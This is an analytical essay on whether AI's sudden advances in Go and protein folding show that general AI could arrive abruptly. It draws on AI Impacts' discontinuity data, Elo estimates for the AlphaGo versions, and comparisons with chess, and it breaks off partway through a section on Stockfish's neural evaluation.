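# Why AI Jumped Ahead in Go and Protein Folding, and Whether General AI Could Do the Same

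## The four properties and the argument built on them

Before 2015, no computer program had come close to beating a professional at the board game Go. By 2017, programs from the London company DeepMind played far better than any human. Researchers had also made little progress for a decade in predicting protein structures, the three-dimensional shapes into which chains of amino acids fold. Between 2018 and 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold programs reduced the average error in these predictions to less than the width of an atom.

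People now cite the jumps in Go and protein folding as evidence in an older dispute over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive gradually or suddenly. AGI means AI that is competent at many kinds of task, including new ones and ones with no agreed score. A sudden arrival would give people less chance to see weaker versions first and adjust. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists what a jump would make more likely: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a single high-stakes moment of deployment, and other abrupt surprises.

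In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) connected Go to general AI. AlphaGo Zero, the strongest version of DeepMind's Go program at the time, learned by playing against copies of itself, without any human games, and passed the human level after three days. Yudkowsky had earlier debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to advance slowly because each field would need its own accumulated knowledge and specialised components. But AlphaGo Zero played better without the Go knowledge humans had accumulated over centuries. Yudkowsky concluded that very fast gains do not even require an AI that improves itself, since a better and simpler design had been enough in Go.

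The counterargument is that Go and protein folding were unusual domains. Each had a precise objective, easy simulation or verification, a fixed public benchmark, and a small field with modest prior investment. AI may not jump ahead in the same way in a domain without those properties. Judging this argument requires a way to measure how sudden an advance was.

### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolating from the past. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. A moderate discontinuity is 10 to 100 years of progress at once, and a large one is 100 years or more. Discontinuities of either size are called "substantial".

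AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation. The researcher estimates the past rate of progress, works out how many years the new advance would have taken at that rate, and subtracts the years that actually passed.

In an invented example, the best program for a type of puzzle solved 20 puzzles an hour in 2010 and 40 in 2020, and a new program solves 80 in 2021. If the trend is a straight line, the past rate of progress is 2 puzzles an hour per year, so the extra 40 represent 20 years of progress. Only one year has passed, so the discontinuity is 19 years. But the two early points also fit a curve that doubles every ten years. On that curve, the step from 40 to 80 represents ten years of progress, and the discontinuity is only 9 years, which is too small to count.

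The choice of curve matters as much in real data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens towards a fixed date. The AI Impacts researchers therefore also judged, case by case, whether a new point clearly departed from a well-established trend, and called those that did "robust".

Measuring a jump in years of progress also makes its size depend on how fast the field was moving. A modest gain can equal decades of progress in a field that has nearly stopped, while an enormous gain may equal only a few years in a fast-moving one. Protein structure prediction had just been through a slow decade when AlphaFold arrived, so the jump looks longer in years than an equal gain would have in a faster field.

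### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts wanted to know how often technologies in general make such jumps, so that it could use this base rate as a starting point for thinking about AI. The group collected about ninety suggestions through online questions, personal contacts and a cash bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. It then pursued cases for which it could find data. By April 2020 it had completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, including the height of the tallest structures, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the temperature at which materials superconduct.

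| | All of 10 years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large and robust discontinuities. The clearest example is nuclear weapons, which brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit weight of explosive.

The share of trends with jumps, 12 out of 38, is high partly because the researchers went looking for jumps and partly because many of the trends run for centuries. The researchers describe their figures as something like an upper bound for technology at large. The average trend had about 0.001 large and robust discontinuities per year, or one in a thousand years. At that rate, a given trend would have about a 2% chance of one in any twenty-year period.

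In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, read up on each, and judged that 12 had seen a "big" discontinuity. Assuming that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, Sempere estimated a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever has a large and robust discontinuity, and about a 1% chance per year for those that do. Multiplying these gives 0.1% per year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Sempere's figure rests on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles and a guess about how many of the discontinuities would pass the stricter test. For AI, Sempere raised the 10% to 30% and said that the adjustment followed no principled method.

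The number of discontinuities also seems to depend on what a trend measures. In the AI Impacts data, the 16 trends that tracked a product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The six that tracked how well a product did its main job averaged 0.3, none of them large. Six trends is a small sample, but nuclear weapons fit the pattern, since the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. If the pattern holds, a leap in a game rating or an accuracy score need not bring an equal leap in the economic or military value of AI.

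Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest around the time of AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped start the current era of AI. For that trend, however, the researchers had only two earlier years to compare with. Neither Go nor protein structure prediction is among the 21 completed cases.

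AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a jump near AGI. The group was not convinced by any of them that AI was more likely to jump than other technologies, though it called the matter an open question. It reached that view in early 2018, when it had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years of progress and called the base rate "extremely low". Given the later count, that description is too strong for moderate jumps but still fits the large and robust ones.

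One of the eleven arguments concerned AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that extended AlphaGo Zero's method to several board games. AI Impacts had not examined the case closely, but it said that at least one substantial discontinuity in recent AI progress, on a measure that had been a focus of some prior effort, would change its mind. Accuracy in protein structure prediction is such a measure, because research groups had competed on it since 1994. If AlphaFold's jump was equal to ten years or more of progress, it meets the test AI Impacts had set beforehand.

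### The four properties

A precise objective is a goal that can be written as a score a computer can calculate. Go has one, because the rules determine who has won at the end of a game. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs DeepMind, asks whether an AI could invent a game as elegant as Go. That task lacks a precise objective, because nobody has a formula for elegance that a program could maximise.

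Easy simulation and easy verification each let a program try things millions of times and find out how it did. A simulator is a program that reproduces a domain well enough for an AI to practise in it. Verification is easy when checking an attempt takes far less time and money than producing a good one by other means. In Go the rules fix which position follows each move, so the simulator is perfect and takes very little computation to run. In a 2018 interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, Hassabis said board games are "quite easy in some ways" because the step from one state to the next is well specified, while the real world is much trickier. Drug development lacks easy verification, since finding out whether a medicine works in people takes long and expensive trials.

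Proteins are a mixed case. Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, the slides of a Nobel lecture, notes that determining a single structure by experiment can take years, so nobody can quickly check a prediction for a protein that no laboratory has measured. But the field had a public store of about 170,000 measured structures. A program could train on these and test itself against them without new experiments, because biologists had already spent several decades measuring them.

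A fixed public benchmark is a shared test with stable rules for comparing rival systems over many years. Protein structure prediction has CASP, a contest held every two years in which groups predict structures that laboratories have not yet published. Literary fiction has no equivalent, because prize juries change and none scores this year's novels on the scale of thirty years ago. A benchmark gives researchers a target. It also lets them estimate how many years of progress a jump represents, which they could not do without a stable scale.

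The fourth property is that the field was small and had received modest investment of people, money and computing power before the jump. Computer Go was such a field before DeepMind took it up. In microchips, by contrast, large companies have competed over each improvement for decades.

AI Impacts gives an economic reason why the size of a field should affect how suddenly it advances. Its example is an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass a certain speed. Manufacturers who foresee this will spend up to nearly a hundred times the old cost to reach that speed, so buyers get a far better gun at a far higher price. Bullet speed may jump without a jump in value for money. The same reasoning suggests that in a crowded field somebody makes each improvement as soon as it is worth having, while in a neglected field possible improvements accumulate until a well-funded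 newcomer makes many of them at once. AI Impacts warns that this argument is theoretical and that it does not know how well the evidence supports the argument.

A commenter under *A prior for technological discontinuities* draws a related distinction between a jump in technology and a jump in spending, and puts AlphaGo in the second group. Outsiders can partly observe spending on a large project, so a jump that comes from spending gives more warning than one that comes from an idea.

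### Where AI does well and where it improves suddenly

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis lists three things that make a problem suitable for AI, which overlap with the four properties. They are a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective function to optimise against, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator, ideally both.

The three form one method. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and a typical protein could in principle take about 10^300 shapes, so no computer can check them all. A neural network first learns which options are plausible, from data or simulated practice. The program then searches among those few and uses the objective to pick the best. Hassabis says that many problems fit this description, and that DeepMind chose to work on nuclear fusion, weather, materials design and mathematics for this reason.

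The criteria predict where AI will do well, but Hassabis does not claim that it will improve suddenly there. Chess shows that AI can do well without sudden improvement. It meets all three criteria because it has a vast number of positions, an unambiguous result and a perfect simulator, and programs became far stronger than any human. Yet AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress in the programs' ratings over more than three decades. Sudden progress can also happen without AI, as it did in 1987, when the record temperature for superconductors rose by 140 years' worth of progress.

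Hassabis's list omits how many people are already working on a problem and how stable their test is. These two properties are the most closely connected to sudden progress, because a neglected field leaves gains for one project to make and a stable test lets everyone see them. An objective and a simulator may explain why a program could master Go, but they do not by themselves explain why it took two years instead of twenty.

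### The argument in premises

The counterargument can now be stated in full.

1. The jumps in Go and protein structure prediction depended on the four properties.
2. Open-ended general capability lacks those properties.
3. So the two jumps are weak evidence that general AI will arrive in a jump.

An abrupt AI advance in a domain without the four properties would refute premise 1. The strongest counterexample would come from a large, well-funded field where checking an attempt is slow and expensive. Smooth progress in a domain with all four would be less damaging, since it would show only that the properties are not enough to cause a jump, which is consistent with the premise. Go and protein folding both have all four properties, at least roughly, so they cannot show which ones mattered. Domains with only some of the properties are more informative. Weather forecasting has a clear score but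 a large field, and self-driving cars have had heavy investment but lack cheap verification.

Premise 2 looks strongest on benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that AI progress is outpacing the tests built to measure it, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this problem by combining many short-lived tests into one scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* questions whether such scales measure equal steps of ability.

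Premise 2 is more open to challenge on verification. Developers now train general models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. If that training made the models equally better at tasks nobody can check easily, general capability would get much of the benefit of easy verification without being easy to verify itself. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast on three of four measures. Those three draw heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before the change. These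 results also give some support to premise 1, since the speed-up appeared where answers are easy to check. A comparable speed-up in work with no automatic check would count against premise 2.

The premise also assumes that general AI is a large field. It is one today, but a new method could change that by making most of the existing investment irrelevant. Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects smoother progress, disagree partly over this possibility.

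The conclusion may not follow even if both premises are true. Yudkowsky conceded in 2017 that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but replied that humans had still needed centuries to learn to play it. On this view, Go shows how fast a good learning method can overtake accumulated human knowledge, and that lesson applies beyond Go. Anyone who argues that the real world is too messy for AI to jump ahead in the same way must then assume that AI will be slow to absorb what humans have learned about it, even though humans learn it from one another within a lifetime. If an AI quickly mastered a trade that has few written rules and usually takes a long apprenticeship, that would be good evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

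Showing that Go and protein folding are weak evidence for a jump does not show that general AI will arrive gradually. Someone who sets those two cases aside still has the low base rate and the record of general models so far to go on. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes six years in which the capability of general models rose predictably with computation and data, but notes that researchers still disagree about whether particular abilities appear suddenly. Most of Yudkowsky's case for a jump rested on AI that improves its own design rather than on Go, and the four properties do not affect that argument.

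## Go, from hobby programs to AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position allows about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves.

Amateur ranks start at about 30 kyu, go down to 1 kyu as players improve, and then go up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own scale from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. When players of unequal strength meet, the weaker one can place extra stones on the board before the game begins. One amateur rank is worth roughly one of these handicap stones, so people often measure strength in stones.

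### Computer Go before DeepMind

Hobbyists and academics wrote most of the early Go programs. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that individuals, pairs or university teams had developed nearly all the programs of the time. Zen and Crazy Stone, the strongest commercial programs, each came from one or two people.

Computer Go began with a few amateurs, and more full-time programmers and teams joined from about 1990, according to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* on the website computer-go.info. The field was still tiny in 2015. That year, the monthly tournaments on KGS, an online Go server, seem to have had between four and eight entrants, according to the same site, and the yearly UEC Cup in Tokyo had 22.

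Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, though progress was uneven. One prize went to programs that could beat young trainee professionals at smaller and smaller handicaps. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point it stayed the same for three years. The early part of the trend is partly guesswork, because programs seldom played in human tournaments before they joined the online Go server KGS.

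Until 2006, most programmers tried to encode what human experts know about Go. According to *Computer Go*, a history of the field, these programs gained almost nothing from faster computers. Programmers then turned to Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, counts who wins, and spends more of its time on the moves that lead to more wins. Faster computers now helped because they could play more of these games. Doubling a program's computing power gave it roughly a 65% chance of beating the same program without the increase. Grace estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in Go.

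### How strong the programs were by 2014

The size of AlphaGo's jump depends on how strong earlier programs were, which is disputed. In September 2021, three writers on the future of AI, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, discussed how suddenly AI might advance. Christiano put the best programs of 2012 at 4 or 5 dan amateur. Yudkowsky doubted this and suspected that those ranks came from narrow kinds of testing, such as very fast games.

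Yudkowsky's suspicion was partly right. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* notes that Zen reached 6 dan on KGS by playing at 15 seconds a move, which leaves a human opponent little time to think. But slower games gave similar results:

- In 2013 Zen beat a top professional with a three-stone handicap, in a game that allowed an hour of thinking time.
- The same year, Crazy Stone beat the 9-dan professional Yoshio Ishida with four stones, while Zen lost to Ishida at the same handicap, as the records of the *Densei matches* show.
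- In 2014 Crazy Stone beat another 9-dan professional, Norimoto Yoda, with four stones, according to *Densei-sen, Chofu, Japan 2014*.
- Later in 2014 Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 without a handicap in a match sponsored by the German company codecentric.

Computer-go.info treats a 9-dan professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur and a four-stone handicap as worth three and a half stones, so a program that beats a 9-dan professional with four stones would be about 5.5 dan. Dickhut's win suggests a level slightly below 6 dan. The British Go Association warns that professionals may not have taken the exhibition games seriously, and each result comes from only a handful of games. But the results all suggest a strength of about 5 or 6 dan, so Christiano's figure looks sound and may even be slightly low. The best programs could already beat most hobby players but were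 still three or four stones behind the top professionals.

### How AlphaGo learned

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes three main stages of training.

1. **Imitating people.** A "policy network" took a board position and gave each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 28 million positions from games between strong amateurs on KGS, raising the probability of whichever move the human had played. It learned to predict 57% of moves in games it had not seen, against 44% for the best earlier system. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).
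2. **Playing itself.** A copy of the network then played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. The rules decided each winner. Training made the moves in won games more likely and those in lost games less likely. After one day on 50 GPUs, the new network beat the imitating one in more than 80% of games.
3. **Judging positions.** A "value network" learned to predict the winner from a position. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised their results and did badly on new positions. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million new games of self-play and took one position from each. Training took another week on 50 GPUs.

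During a match, AlphaGo used the rules to follow possible sequences of moves. It favoured moves that the policy network rated highly or that had turned out well so far in the search. At the end of each sequence, it averaged the value network's prediction with the result of one quick game played out from there. It then played the move it had explored most often.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though Fan won two of five faster, informal games. It was the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

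### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero had no human games to imitate. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a network with random settings, which at first played random moves. A single network now did both jobs. For any position it produced a list of move probabilities, **p**, and a prediction of the winner, *v*, between −1 and 1. Training repeated a loop:

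1. In each position, the program searched ahead 1,600 times, which took about 0.4 seconds. The rules gave the exact position after every move it considered. The search produced a new list of move probabilities, **π**, which was usually better than **p** because it came from looking ahead.
2. The program chose a move using **π** and played on until the game ended. The rules then gave the result, *z*, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
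3. Training adjusted the network's settings, *θ*, to reduce the quantity (*z* − *v*)² − **π**·log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖². The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third discourages extreme settings, which helps to prevent memorisation.
4. The new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it took over and generated the next games.

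The loop works because searching improves on the network's first guess. Once the network learns to make that better guess without searching, the next search starts from it and improves on it again. The actual results of games serve as a check, because without them the network would learn only from its own estimates.

Both steps therefore needed exact rules, the first to simulate the game and the second to score it. DeepMind had to choose its rules carefully because the usual human ways of counting are ambiguous if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. Self-play used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which also works for unfinished positions.

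In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. In a second run, with a larger network, it played 29 million games in 40 days and then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same learning method as Zero but started from human games.

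Such training is only possible when practice games can be played very quickly. Someone who played one-hour games without a break would need about 560 years to play 4.9 million of them. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Axios that 4.9 million was "vastly more" games than Lee had needed to become a champion (*New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017).

Practice games were easy to generate but still took a lot of hardware. At 0.4 seconds a move and 150 moves a game, each game lasts about a minute, so playing 4.9 million games one after another would take more than nine years. Finishing in three days meant playing the equivalent of more than a thousand games at once.

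### The size of the jump

The Elo scale measures playing strength. A player rated *d* points higher should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of games, so a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. DeepMind's two papers put the AlphaGo versions and earlier programs on the same Elo scale. The last column of the table shows how many years each gain would have taken at 200 points a year, Christiano's estimate of the earlier trend.

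| Program | Date | Processors used in play | Elo | Gain | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 version | 32 CPUs | 1,929 | – | – |
| AlphaGo (Fan Hui match) | October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 1,215 | 6.1 |
| AlphaGo (Lee Sedol match) | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 595 | 3.0 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 1,119 | 5.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 327 | 1.6 |

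TPUs are Google's own chips for running neural networks. *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Taken literally, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 5,600.

In the 2021 discussion, Christiano calculated that AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 rating points above what Christiano took to be a 2012 program. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress. It had taken about five, so the advance came some 11 years early. Christiano then lowered this estimate because at least two of the years came from more hardware during play, and because ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences at the top. That suggested seven to nine years, but Christiano's final best guess, "all things considered", was about ten.

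The starting date is uncertain. The 3,200-point gap matches Crazy Stone, but Silver and colleagues list the version they tested as the 2015 one. Counting from 2015, the advance took only two years and came 14 years early, before any deductions. But the best programs had already reached 6 dan on KGS by about 2012 and had barely risen above that rank since, so a 2012 program may have been nearly as strong as the one DeepMind tested. If so, Christiano's figure still holds.

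The estimate also depends on the assumed rate of progress. DeepMind equates one amateur rank with about 230 points, so if programs gained a full rank each year, 3,256 points would represent 14 years of progress instead of 16.

These choices give a jump of roughly seven to 14 years, a range that includes the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. None of the four steps in the table reaches ten years by itself, so Go passes the test only if the four versions, which one laboratory released over two years, count as a single advance. The change looks even less abrupt over a longer period. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to beating the best humans.

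### Corrections for hardware and self-play

The day before the Lee Sedol match, Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before deciding how surprising AlphaGo was. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program on record. Brundage pointed out that with a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. Comparing the full version with Crazy Stone meant comparing a well-funded project with a small one.

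However, the single-GPU result overstates the role of hardware. That version had a rating of 2,181, but the same machine with two GPUs reached 2,738. One GPU was probably too little to run both networks properly. With two, AlphaGo was about 800 points above Crazy Stone, a gap equal to four years of progress, and it ran on a machine that a university group could have afforded.

AlphaGo Zero, which used most of its computation in training, makes hardware during play look even less important. It ran on four TPUs, against 48 for the version that beat Lee. When Silver and colleagues removed the search and let the network play its first choice without looking ahead, it still had a rating of 3,055, more than 1,100 points above Crazy Stone.

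The correction for self-play is harder to make. A program that trains by beating its earlier versions may become especially good at beating those versions, so its lead over them can exaggerate its lead over anyone else. Silver and colleagues say that AlphaGo's ratings would have been "unrealistically high" for this reason without the matches against Fan and Lee, which tie the scale to human players up to about the level of the Lee Sedol version. Above that level, the ratings of Master and AlphaGo Zero come from games among DeepMind's own programs, and these 1,446 points make up 44% of the whole gap. Master won all 60 of its games against professionals, which confirms that it was far stronger than people, but a perfect score can't be used to measure how much stronger.

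### Elo points or stones

Christiano's first estimate in the 2021 discussion was smaller. Christiano said that the AlphaGo of October 2015 was four or five stones better than the programs of 2012, with one of those stones coming from extra computing power. That was close to the trend of one stone a year. AlphaGo Zero added about eight more stones, so Christiano estimated that it was five or six years ahead of schedule.

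Yudkowsky objected that Elo was the obvious measure and that switching to stones could hide a break in the trend. Someone looking back can try different measures until one makes the past look predictable. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps.

Christiano replied that "stone" was only a name for the Elo difference between neighbouring amateur ranks, and that the graph showing progress of one stone a year dated from before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the first point. The reply shows that Christiano did not choose the measure in hindsight, and his later figure of ten years uses Elo directly.

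But Yudkowsky was right that the choice of measure can matter. In actual handicap stones, the best professionals were about three and a half stones ahead of the programs of 2014, or three and a half years at the old rate of progress. In Elo, the gap was from Crazy Stone's 1,929 to about 3,500, the rating Brundage gives for Lee, or nearly eight years at the old rate. The two measures differ because the top players are close together in stones, but the better one still wins most of the games.

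This helps explain why forecasts differed so much. Brundage reports that Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go within four years, which was one year too early. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, expected it to take another decade. AlphaGo Zero surpassed humans by a surprising margin, but Yamashita's forecast suggests that the date when programs first passed humans was not very surprising.

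### Go and the four properties

Go has a precise objective and can be simulated perfectly. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz added that Go involves no chance or hidden information. A program can therefore prepare for any opponent by preparing for a strong one. Mowshowitz wondered whether self-play would work as well in games with hidden information, where a program might develop habits that a different kind of opponent could exploit.

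However, Go had these two properties long before 2015. According to Silver and colleagues, two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, also learned from self-play but reached only a weak amateur level. Monte Carlo programs had used the rules as a simulator since 2006 and improved by about one stone a year. Exact rules made AlphaGo possible, but something else must explain the timing of the jump.

Go meets the third property less fully. KGS ranks and regular tournaments gave programmers a shared public scale, but the hardware ranged from two-core laptops at an event in November 2014 to the 1,202 CPUs that AlphaGo used a year later. AlphaGo also skipped the regular computer tournaments, so its rating comes mainly from a tournament DeepMind ran internally, and the public benchmark recorded the slow trend well but missed most of the jump.

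The fourth property fits best. Brundage estimates that the AlphaGo team had 15 to 20 people, while most of its rivals had one or two. Earlier spending on Go had been small, but AlphaGo also drew on years of investment in neural networks for recognising images, so counting only the spending on Go understates what the jump cost. AlphaGo Zero took its network design from image recognition. Switching to the newer "residual" design raised its rating by more than 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

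### What the large laboratory contributed

DeepMind took up Go just as neural networks became useful for it, so it is hard to separate the effect of a bigger team from that of a better method. Tests of AlphaGo with parts removed show roughly how much the method contributed. With neither network, it was an ordinary Monte Carlo program with a rating of 1,457. Adding the policy network raised the rating to 2,416, and then adding the value network raised it to 2,890. Spreading the work over many machines added only 250 points more.

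The policy network gave the largest gain, and other groups were already building similar networks. Brundage describes how one or two researchers at Facebook improved their program, darkforest, by two or three ranks in a few months, bringing it to a solid 5 dan. Neural networks would probably have pushed Go programs above the old trend without DeepMind, although even Facebook's small team had access to 64 GPUs.

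Going much further took resources that hobbyists did not have. The first AlphaGo needed about a month of training on 50 GPUs, and AlphaGo Zero needed the equivalent of a thousand simultaneous games. DeepMind could also pay a team of specialists to try new designs for several years. Most of the jump's speed probably came from moving the work to a large laboratory, though a smaller acceleration would probably have happened anyway. No one has measured how much each cause contributed, and the two depended on each other, since extra computing power had helped Go programs little before 2006.

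Christiano and Yudkowsky draw different lessons from this. Christiano argues that rapid progress was possible because there had been "extremely little investment" in Go before. Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, stresses that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained very little that was new to AI. Both descriptions are accurate, because the small field of computer Go had not yet had the people or computers to make full use of tools developed in the larger field of AI.

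Another question on Issawiki is whether progress looked sudden inside DeepMind. The published results suggest that it was fast but came in stages. Each network added several hundred points, four versions followed within two years, each stronger than the last, and AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly during training. Outsiders saw only a few of these stages, so the advance looked more abrupt to them than it would have to the people running the tests.

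## Chess and Stratego, two games with different amounts of prior work

Comparing chess with Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, can help show how much the small field mattered in Go. Like Go, both games have exact rules, a clear way to win and a perfect simulator. But companies, universities and volunteers had worked on chess for decades before DeepMind took it up, while only a few hobbyists and students had written programs for Stratego. If a small field makes a jump more likely, programs should have improved steadily at chess and suddenly at Stratego.

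### The chess rating record

Alan Turing published the first program that could play a full game of chess in 1951. Companies were selling chess computers by the 1980s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) calls chess the most widely studied domain in the history of AI.

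From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by playing them against one another on standard home computers at tournament speed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the top rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and assumes a straight-line trend. The only jump it reports, in 2008, equaled four years of progress, below the ten-year threshold.

The last column of this table continues the average gain from 1984 to 2007, about 57 points a year.

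| End of year | Top program | Rating | Rating on the 1984–2007 trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1,631 | 1,631 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2,935 | 2,935 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3,238 | 2,992 |
| 2012 | Deep Rybka 4 | 3,221 | 3,218 |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 3,502 | 3,559 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3,573 | 3,672 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 3,586 | 3,842 |

In 2008, a much stronger version of the program Rybka came out, and the testers moved some programs to a faster computer at the same time. The average program on the list gained about 120 points then, which is probably close to what the new hardware contributed. Without those points, the jump shrinks from about four years of progress to about two. The top rating then stopped rising, and by 2012 it was back on the old trend.

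The Swedish list omits Deep Blue because it ran on hardware that IBM had built for it. A Go list with the same rule would have left out AlphaGo. The Swedish list could therefore miss a jump made by a large laboratory, and DeepMind's results in chess are the best check on that.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero used almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero. The main change was to predict the average result of a game instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can end in a draw. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games. Starting from random moves, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training.

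Stockfish is a free program that volunteers maintain. When it played AlphaZero, it judged positions by features such as pawn structure and king safety, which chess experts had written and tuned by hand. It searched 70 million positions a second, against AlphaZero's 80,000. In their 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

Critics objected to the playing conditions, which included a fixed minute for every move. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a longer evaluation that allowed three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move and ran Stockfish on the same number of processor cores as in the computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six.

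If a draw counts as half a win, the first result corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points and the second to about 50. At 57 points a year, those leads represent one or two years of progress. The Stockfish version was already about a year old, so AlphaZero came at most about a year early, but in Go, AlphaGo Zero came roughly ten years early.

The same laboratory used nearly the same method in both games, and its programs learned quickly in both. The jump was small in chess because existing programs were already far better than any human. If only a few hobbyists had written chess programs before 2017, AlphaZero would have looked like a jump of decades. This comparison is the best evidence from games that prior work affects the size of a jump.

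Draws complicate the comparison because, as Silver and colleagues note, they are frequent in chess and compress the Elo scale. AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 games that had a winner, which suggests a much clearer superiority than 50 points. But Stockfish's later progress suggests that the lead was not enormous. Its developers put version 11 150 points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero two years earlier, a gain they made without a neural network. Version 11 and AlphaZero did not play each other, so this doesn't prove that version 11 would have won, but it does show that ordinary work could produce a gain of similar size in about two years.

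Shogi, or Japanese chess, looks like a case between chess and Go. The best shogi programs had only recently beaten human champions when AlphaZero played the leading one, Elmo. AlphaZero won 90 games, drew two and lost eight, a lead of about 400 Elo points. The investment explanation predicts a larger jump in a less developed game, but shogi also has far fewer draws than chess. Draws shrink Elo gaps, so part of the difference between the two games comes from the scale.

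### Neural evaluation in Stockfish

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced its hand-written formula for judging positions with a neural network, but kept its traditional search. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network learned from millions of positions that a program had evaluated by searching a moderate number of moves ahead. Each move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it. This idea, which came from shogi programmers, made the network fast enough for an ordinary processor.

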